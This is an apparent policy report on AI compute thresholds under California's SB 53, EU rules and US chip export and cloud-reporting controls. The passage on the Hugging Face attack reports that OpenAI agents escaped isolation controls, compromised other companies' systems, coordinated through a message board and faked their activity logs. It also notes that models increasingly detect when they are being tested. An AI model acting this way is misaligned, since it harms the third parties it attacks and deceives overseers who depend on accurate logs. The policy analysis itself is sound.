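Two events tested SB 53, California's law on frontier models, in 2026, its first year. In the summer, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and a state official said the law didn't require a report. In December, a co-founder of Anthropic revealed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the law's training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The European thresholds are lower and cover more models, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026.

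Nobody outside government can yet count what the California threshold has caught, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. The best evidence so far is what companies have chosen to disclose.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

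At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He could have meant either of two things, because a developer must report only if the model is a frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the event is also on the law's list of critical safety incidents. The list has four entries:

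- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

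There is no sign that the attack injured anyone or did the billion dollars of damage that could make it a catastrophe under the law, so the remaining ground for reporting it is deception. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer. The law makes an exception for deception during some evaluations, but OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking, and a lawyer could argue that the exception covers only tests of deception. The developer would also have to accept that the episode showed a higher catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which introduces a bill to amend SB 53, says it is unclear whether the attack met the reporting threshold.

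#### Was the compute threshold the reason?

The state's explanation concerns the type of incident. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a security breach. The state then reviewed its AI safety laws in November 2026. The headline recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, but not a lower compute threshold.

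State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the attack would have fallen under SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Both bills set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so if Wiener is right, the threshold is not why SB 53 didn't cover the attack.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who made the December disclosure, thinks that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. But he also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so he may not know how much compute OpenAI's models took to train, and OpenAI hasn't published the figure.

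The table shows how the two conditions interact. A "wider list" means one that includes attacks like this one.

| Compute used to train the models | Current list of incidents | Wider list |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 | Probably no report | Report |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26, with the threshold at 10^26 | No report | No report |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26, with the threshold at 10^25 | Probably no report | Report |

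On the state's reading, the list of incidents alone ruled out a report. Compute may also have been an obstacle, but lowering the threshold alone would have changed nothing. AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's bill, would make loss-of-control incidents like this one reportable within 24 hours. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*.

Because of the same list, SB 53 could reveal little about sector-specific systems even with a very low compute threshold. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident and covers only a few kinds of event, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. The first version of the Epic sepsis model missed 1,709 cases in one study, but these were not a single incident, and the model didn't deceive its developer or escape anyone's control. Knight Capital's router lost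 $460 million, less than half the law's billion-dollar mark. The care-management score harmed patients by working as designed, so there was no incident to report.

Under AB 1, one death or serious injury would be enough to count as catastrophic, down from more than 50, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). This would bring the definition closer to the scale of ordinary medical harm, but only for frontier models.

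#### What the public learned instead

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later laws. By that standard, the law did badly in this case. OpenAI published its own account and let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. But it restricted them to 18 days of activity, even though it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

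Mission Local lists other cases that the law didn't cover, including ones at Anthropic and Meta and one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law, but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

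### Anthropic's disclosure

Leading developers normally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. On 4 December 2026, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took considerably less.

The figure appears to include reinforcement learning and other post-training. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish confirmed this in a follow-up. That makes the figure a better match for SB 53, which counts later training as well as the original run.

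The disclosure leaves out a good deal:

- **Names and totals.** McCandlish didn't say which models were below 10^26, how many there were or how much compute each one took.
- **The strongest models.** In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too.
- **Weighting.** "Most" counts every model equally, so several small, cheap models could make up much of the majority.
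- **Larger parent models.** If Anthropic distilled some of these models from bigger ones, part of their ability came from compute that may not be in the total.

Despite these gaps, the statement is unusually useful evidence about a threshold in force. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, so its developer doesn't owe the transparency report required for a new frontier model. Some of the most capable models therefore fell outside the legal definition written for them. Anthropic could still have duties as a company, because training a single model above the threshold makes it a frontier developer.

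The 4 × 10^26 FLOP frontier run in the first section's table was an example with invented inputs. Most of the year's Claude models evidently used less than a quarter of that compute. Outside estimates of other developers' compute could also be too high or too low.

McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its rivals. If so, two models released in the same month could be equally capable but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. That would weaken the assumption that frontier developers use similar methods. He attributes much of Anthropic's recent progress to better algorithms, and he expects AI systems to further speed up research on algorithms. He thinks regulators should consider what a model can do and how much it accelerates research, along with the size of the training run.

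But the disclosure provides little evidence about systems trained with far less compute. A model that takes a tenth of 10^26 FLOP still needs a hundred million times as much compute as the scan classifier. McCandlish described a gap between two ways of identifying the most capable general-purpose models. That gap doesn't show that anyone can build such a model with little compute, and it isn't evidence about the safety of credit scores or diagnostic tools.

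### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it would cover more of the Claude models. He has no figures from other developers, so this is a guess, but it counts slightly against the suspicion that Anthropic wants the rule to burden its rivals.

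On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised that concern about burdens. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models, could cover smaller firms whose models are much less capable. He also argued that large companies can more easily absorb the fixed costs of safety rules.

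The argument that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms is arithmetically correct. A hypothetical compliance cost of $1 million a year would take 10% of a start-up's $10 million research budget, but 0.02% of a larger company's $5 billion budget. A small firm could also plausibly exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations implies about $7 million for 10^25, and computation has become cheaper since.

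Sacks's comparison with 10^27 looks weaker after McCandlish's statement four days later. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26, they exceed a threshold of 10^25 by less than a factor of ten, and some may be close to it. AB 1 would also limit the burden, because its strongest duties would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, which excludes the start-up in the example. The start-up would still have the duties that apply to every frontier developer, and Sacks's objection holds for those.

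#### How many models each line would cover

The 2025 forecast *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore roughly double the number of models covered. Because one company can release several models, the 84 additional models would bring in fewer than 84 additional companies.

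The forecast predates Anthropic's disclosure. If other estimates of frontier training runs are also too high, fewer models will pass 10^26 than forecast, and more will fall between the two thresholds. The choice of threshold would then matter more than the median forecasts suggest.

The forecast also includes a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so regulators could examine each one closely. However, the compute used in the largest run is usually secret, so a developer would need its rivals' figures to know whether it was covered.

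Most sector-specific systems use far too little training compute for any of these options to cover them. RoseTTAFold would need about 27,000 times as much to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the second version of the Epic sepsis model would need about 500 billion times as much. Even Qwen2.5 72B, a general-purpose model, falls slightly short of that threshold. The dispute is about which language models to regulate and who should pay for the regulation.

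### Smaller and modified models in Europe

The Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP is the lowest now in force, but it is only an indicator of generality. Near the threshold, classification depends mainly on what the model can do. The guidelines exempt models above the threshold that can do only one task, and they count a model below it as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

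The resulting duties are also modest and don't include testing for dangerous capabilities. But a company building a medical or financial product on the model needs to understand that model, and the required documents can help.

#### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

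Take the medical software company from the first section, which trains a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of clinical notes. Suppose the original developer used 15 trillion tokens. By the 6PD rule:

- The original training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The company's own training takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

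The threshold is 5,000 times the compute the company used. Both runs involve the same number of parameters, so that number cancels out and the threshold becomes a third of the tokens used in the original run. To reach it, the company would need to train on five trillion tokens of clinical text, or ten billion notes at 500 tokens each.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff under the guidelines is instead a third of the relevant threshold. For a model without systemic risk, that is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This company's cutoff would then be 63 times lower than if it had known the true figure, but its own training would still use only about one-eightieth of the compute needed to reach it.

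A relative rule can also impose new duties on the company with the less capable model. Suppose two companies each use 5 × 10^23 FLOP for further training. One starts from the model above and adds 8% to its training compute, so it has no new duties. The other starts from a model that took 10^24 FLOP and adds 50%, so it becomes a provider, even though its model is probably less capable than the first company's.

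The rule also has little to do with how much a modification changes the risk. The researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat for $200 would have used far less than a third of the original compute. So would a company that fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. It may have duties under the AI Act's high-risk rules once those apply, but they would come from how the product is used.

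#### Modified models in California

In California, by contrast, a company that modifies a model is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the definition of a frontier model, according to the statutory definitions published by the California Department of Technology. To reach that threshold, the medical software company would need about 240,000 times as much compute as it used, even if it started from a model that had already passed 10^26 operations.

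The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have added a cost test. A fine-tuned version of a covered model could have counted as a covered model itself if the extra training passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the clinical training run would cost about $300.

All three rules would leave this company out, and by such wide margins that the choice among them hardly matters for it.

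#### Designation below 10^25

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, which is the most direct way for European law to correct a compute threshold that misses a dangerous model. It isn't clear that the Commission has ever used this power. The AI Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually be public.

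If the Commission has made no designations so far, that would be little evidence of whether smaller models are safe. It has had enforcement powers for only a few months, and the largest models are an obvious place to begin. It has also never been able to designate a sepsis score or a lending model, because its designation power covers only general-purpose models.

### Revenue, spending, users and capability

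Lawmakers have tried to make up for the weaknesses of compute by adding other measures, such as revenue in SB 53. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents. They also removed a provision from an earlier version that let the Attorney General adjust the definition to keep up with technology. As a result, no state agency could simply change the compute threshold when Anthropic began to recommend 10^25 in June 2026.

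Two bills introduced in December 2026 base their thresholds on research spending instead of revenue. AB 1 sets the threshold at $100 million a year. SB 27 would limit how much of their compute the biggest companies can devote to AI research. It applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in twelve months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Spending includes computation and staff pay.

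Three invented companies show the effect.

| Company | SB 53 | AB 1 | SB 27's research limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue, $2 billion of research spending and a model at 5 × 10^26 | Covered, but without the duties of a large developer | Covered in full | Covered |
| Start-up with $20 million of research spending and a model at 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
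| Hospital software company with $3 billion of revenue and a sepsis score at 2 × 10^13 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Research spending is better than revenue for identifying a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing yet. But all three laws require a company to pass both the compute threshold and the financial one, so the financial threshold can exempt a start-up but cannot extend the laws to the hospital software company. To cover that company, the laws would have to make the additional measure an alternative to compute.

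A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has a longer list of company thresholds, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than 500 employees in AI work, and thresholds for revenue, research spending and compute. It also requires the company's systems to meet a test of frontier capability, so it too would leave out the maker of a small medical score, however large the company.

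#### California's tests of a good definition

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review of SB 53's definitions, including similar thresholds elsewhere and public comments. The department must also aim for definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before they train or release a model, and that outsiders can verify. The table applies these three tests to the five measures.

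| Measure | Known in advance | Simple | Verifiable by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly, from the training plan | Fairly, apart from disputes over what to include | Seldom, because developers keep it secret |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | Yes for listed companies, less so for private ones |
| Research spending | Mostly, from budgets | Less so, because staff and chips serve several purposes | Seldom, without an audit |
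| Number of users | No, only after release | Only if it is clear who counts as a user | Partly |
| Tested capability | No, only once there is a model to test | No | Yes, if outsiders can run the tests |

Compute does well on timing, the advantage its defenders emphasise, but poorly on verification. Outsiders were wrong about Anthropic's models until the company corrected them, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were above 10^26 operations.

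Capability tests come closest to measuring the hazard, but a developer can't run them before training, and recent models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested. Pretraining loss might give an earlier indication. Kaplan notes that it can forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining, but not how much later training will add.

The number of users comes closest to measuring exposure, and the EU already uses a version of it. When the Commission decides whether to designate a general-purpose model, it presumes a high impact on the market if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. For sector-specific systems, a useful count would be the number of people a system scores, not the number of business users. The second Epic sepsis model had only 731 hospitals as users in 2025, but those hospitals treat a very large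 number of patients. Commercial care-management scores affect about 200 million Americans a year through a much smaller number of buyers.

The three tests also apply differently to such systems. The maker of a sepsis score can estimate from its contracts how many patients the score will assess. Capability is also simpler to test, because the score performs only one task, and the Michigan researchers showed that outsiders can check it with a hospital's records.

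None of the three tests concerns harm, so an arbitrary rule could pass them all by being known in advance, simple and easy to verify. The statute guards against arbitrary rules by requiring definitions that fit models and developers at the frontier, but this keeps smaller systems out of the yearly review regardless of the evidence about them. The department stopped accepting public comments for its first review on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face came to light and six months before McCandlish's disclosure.

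## What chip tracking and cloud reporting can see of small training runs

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so an authority that wants to check a figure or find an unreported model needs other records, such as those showing who buys AI chips, where the chips are and who rents time on them. Governments already collect some of this information, mainly to keep advanced chips away from rival countries.

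Sastry and colleagues think compute is easier to monitor than data, algorithms or trained models, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. But the training they describe as detectable uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while most sector-specific systems need one server or less for training.

### What each record contains

| Record | What it shows | What it shows about a model's purpose |
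|---|---|---|
| Export licence or chip registry | Who holds which chips, and how many | At most, the use the buyer declared |
| Location verification | Where a chip is | Nothing |
| Cloud customer records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Nothing, unless the provider asks |
| Developer's report | Which model the developer trained, and with how much compute | As much as the form requires |

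Export licences mostly depend on who the buyer is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips even if it operates in another country. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry of who holds AI chips. They use "AI chips" to mean high-end chips for data centres, so the registry would not list a gaming card in a laboratory's desktop computer.

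One way to verify a chip's location is to have a computer at a known place send it a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from that computer. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia's H100. The check could show that a chip sold to a company in Brazil is not in China. It would not show whether the chip was being used to design toxins or score loans, or was sitting idle.

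Cloud providers know more about a training run than chip tracking reveals, because they bill customers for the computing they use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists what providers can observe, including the type and number of chips, the hours used, the network connections and the power drawn. Each provider sees only its own customers, and none sees training on a server that a hospital runs itself. Software can also use such signals to recognise AI training, and Ansari cites a test in which it was 95% accurate across ten model designs. This method distinguishes training from other computing, such as a climate simulation, but doesn't show whether the model being trained is dangerous.

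Providers could learn about a customer's purpose through checks like those banks carry out. Ansari describes checks that cover a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. The provider would learn the purpose from what the customer wrote on a form, and it could ask someone renting a single chip for the same information.

A counter built into the chip would measure training compute most directly, though even a perfect one would record only the number of operations. H100s already count their operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults. Ansari cites an estimate that a version fit for regulation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

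All of these records become less reliable when someone wants to mislead the authorities, and researchers have done little testing of how much less.

### The smallest run that chip records can reveal

The hardware method from the first section also gives the length of a training run. This is the training compute divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of an H100, delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. At that rate, the training times are as follows.

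| Training compute (FLOP) | 8 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 × 10^20, the upper estimate for RoseTTAFold | 1.3 days | 15 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 10^23 | About a year | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 99 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 990 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

The shortest times are theoretical, since developers can't spread a small job efficiently over thousands of chips.

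As the table shows, chip records put an upper limit on how much compute an organisation could have used for training. A university that owns eight chips and rents none can't have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, whatever it reports. A holder of 10,000 chips could have done so in a month, which gives an authority a reason to ask. The limit is informative at the frontier because so few organisations have a high one.

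For small systems, the ceiling is far too high to be useful. One chip can train the scan classifier from the first section in two hours, including its general training on photographs, and the second Epic sepsis model in a twentieth of a second. Almost any organisation with a computer could have trained these systems, so knowing that an organisation owns a chip adds no useful information about whether it could have done so.

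#### What an ordinary group can use

Published counts of the chips in hospitals, banks and university groups are scarce, but known projects give some idea. RoseTTAFold's developers used eight chips of a slower type than the one in the table. BloombergGPT's developers used 512, a large number for a company outside the AI industry. A well-equipped university group or hospital department might have one server with eight chips, and many others share a server or rent one for a few hours. A large bank with 64 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 45 days.

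Monitoring electricity use has a similar limit. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A server with eight modern chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric shower, which is too little to identify from a hospital's electricity bill. Ansari also found no published study of how often power data would produce false alarms.

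#### The limit in chip-hours and dollars

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. The chip in the table performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run at the threshold of 10^23 FLOP takes about 69,000 chip-hours. That would cost about $70,000 at the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used.

A bill for 69,000 chip-hours doesn't show how the customer used them. The customer may have trained one model with 10^23 FLOP, trained 270 models with as much compute each as RoseTTAFold, or only run finished models, which can be done on the same chips.

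A reporting threshold low enough to cover the training of one model of RoseTTAFold's size would be about 260 chip-hours, or $260. At that level, cloud providers would also have to report students' course projects.

### How many lawful users a line at 10^23 would cover

Chip records show capacity, so a monitoring rule based on them would have to cover everyone who *could* reach 10^23 FLOP. Eight chips are enough to reach that total in a year.

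The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, 4,000 banks and 200 major research universities. If 5% of the hospitals and banks each keep an eight-chip server busy all year, and ten research groups at each university do the same, that makes 500 hospitals and banks and 2,000 university groups, or 2,500 users. These shares are guesses, but even if the true number were half as large, the line would cover more than a thousand lawful users, not counting drug companies, start-ups, insurers or anyone abroad.

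Capacity figures from Europe support the same conclusion. *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives the machines' combined speed as 800 exaflops, or 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they would perform about 10^28 FLOP a year. If a tenth of that went to projects averaging 2 × 10^23 FLOP, there would be about 5,000 such projects. But manufacturers often advertise speeds for less precise arithmetic than training normally uses. If the speed at training precision is a quarter of the advertised one and the average large project uses 10^24 FLOP, the number falls to about 250.

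By comparison, the median forecast in the previous section is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide by the end of 2028. An authority could talk to all of their developers, but not to several thousand research groups, most of which would never have trained anything near 10^23 FLOP in a single run.

A rule could instead cover only single runs above 10^23, which would produce far fewer reports. But the authority could not use a chip registry or a cloud bill to distinguish one large run from many small ones, so it would depend on what developers chose to report. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to check them.

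### Where the rules stand

#### Remote access to advanced chips

For years American export controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, said in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data centre abroad could therefore rent chips to a company that was not allowed to import them.

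A new rule narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

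The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. If the speed in the table is for 16-bit numbers, that chip has a TPP of 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, and the threshold is 750 such chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, which would put the threshold at about 760 chips.

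With 750 chips, a customer could reach 10^23 FLOP in under four days, but would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25. The threshold fits the rule's aim of limiting access to large-scale computing. It is too high to provide much information about small models, since an eight-chip server has only about 1% of the TPP needed to meet it.

A small user could still come under the rule by accident. The total applies to a whole data centre, or to several linked ones, and from Morrison Foerster's description, it seems to combine the computing of all customers from the listed countries. A Chinese hospital renting eight chips could therefore be in a data centre that needs a licence. That requirement would depend on the hospital's nationality and the other customers' computing, not on how the hospital's model affected patients.

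Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Applying this exemption requires knowing what the chips are for, which the chip count doesn't show.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Those reports cover shipments and could improve the record of where chips go, but they don't cover the models trained on those chips.

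An earlier American rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires buyers in China that receive chips under it to screen remote users and keep out prohibited parties. This screening, too, is mainly a check on who the users are.

#### Location verification in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips have gone somewhere they aren't allowed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

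Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options under the bill: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chip itself. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the bill doesn't require location signals. The department would have up to a year after the law passed to impose a requirement, according to the committee's text as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The text covers advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it wouldn't cover an American hospital's chips unless the hospital sent them abroad.

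The chip industry's public and private views seem to differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing.

The side effects of chip tracking are also disputed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a built-in location function would give attackers a new way into the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. Both could be partly right, because a function that reveals only distance can still contain a security flaw. A hospital abroad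 that processes patient records on these chips would have more reason to worry about such a flaw than about revealing its location.

In July 2026, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) suggested that the bill would go into the Senate's annual defence bill. It was not yet law on 8 December, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that it was in the House's version of the defence bill and that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

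#### Reporting by cloud providers and developers

The United States came closest to systematic reporting under Executive Order 14110. Ansari notes that, besides the duties on developers described earlier, the order covered computing clusters that had very fast internal networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. The order also called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

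The cluster line corresponds to 100,000 of the chips in the table. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP, the order's main threshold for models, in 29 days. The line therefore matched that threshold quite well, but it was too high for the order's threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP. The same cluster could do that much training in about 42 minutes, and a university could do it in a year on a server with eight of the chips. To find biological models, the government would have had to rely on developers coming forward.

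The order's revocation in January 2025 also removed the basis for the permanent quarterly reports that the Commerce Department had proposed. Ansari thinks the episode still showed that cloud reporting is administratively workable. That conclusion is reasonable for a few providers with very large clusters, but the episode offers little evidence about the cost of covering every provider that rents out an eight-chip server.

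The government has also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip exports to many countries. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. Even the Diffusion Rule, which was much broader than its successor, did not cover limited amounts of computing power, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

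### The case for leaving small-scale computing out

Monitoring poses risks to people who have done nothing wrong. Sastry and colleagues warn that it could compromise personal privacy, leak commercial and strategic information, and give power to whoever controls a central record. Even a total of chip-hours can be sensitive. A sudden rise in a drug company's computing might reveal a new project to a competitor, and the company's stated purpose for the computing would reveal more.

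Reporting also adds proportionally more to the cost of small runs. Suppose a report takes $5,000 of staff time and legal advice. It would add 0.007% to the cost of a $70 million run of 10^26 FLOP, and about 7% to the cost of a run of 10^23 FLOP. For a model the size of RoseTTAFold, the report would cost almost 20 times as much as the training.

False alarms would be common even with a good test. If five of the 2,500 American users in the estimate were doing something dangerous, a test that classified 95% of both dangerous and harmless users correctly would probably flag all five, along with about 125 harmless users, so only one alarm in 26 would be real. No such test exists, and the 95% accuracy that Ansari cites is for the much easier task of recognising that a computer is training an AI model at all.

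These drawbacks might be justified if monitoring caught the systems that do harm, but it would mostly miss harmful hospital and bank software. A complete record of the computing behind the care-management score, for example, would not have revealed its bias. The case against monitoring is weaker for biological models, because a single small model might help with something catastrophic, but chip records would still show an ordinary amount of computing by an ordinary laboratory.

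### The case for some coverage

Authorities can exempt small users from compulsory monitoring and still know something about them. As long as compute figures are missing for most biological models and medical devices, nobody can test whether risk rises with compute in these fields, or notice if it starts to.

Shared research clusters are a good place to collect figures on training compute by field. Researchers usually describe their project when they apply for time, so the operator already has a record of what the chip-hours were for. The operator could publish yearly totals for each field, such as how many projects trained biological models, how much compute they used, and how many runs exceeded 10^23 FLOP. It should leave out very small groups, since a table showing one hospital project in a region would identify the hospital.

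Such totals could help a government estimate whether a threshold for biology would cover five developers or five hundred. They could also show whether training runs are growing again after the slowdown that Epoch AI found. A government couldn't use them to identify a dangerous model, and they would leave out most companies, which own their machines or rent from commercial clouds.

Research groups could add detail by voluntarily logging each model's purpose, training data, compute and any safety tests, and giving reviewers access on request. Groups that volunteer would probably be more careful than average, so their records would be a poor basis for estimating how many models have safeguards. The records would still let researchers compare compute with tested capabilities, which is rarely done in this field.

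Authorities can track the few small models that justify closer attention through their training data instead of the chips used. The secure research environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for sensitive pathogen data could log every model trained inside them, including one that took an hour on a single chip. An authority would then know who trained the model and on what data, which a chip registry would not show. The log would affect only scientists who asked for restricted data, so the thousands of other groups with an eight-chip server would have nothing to report.
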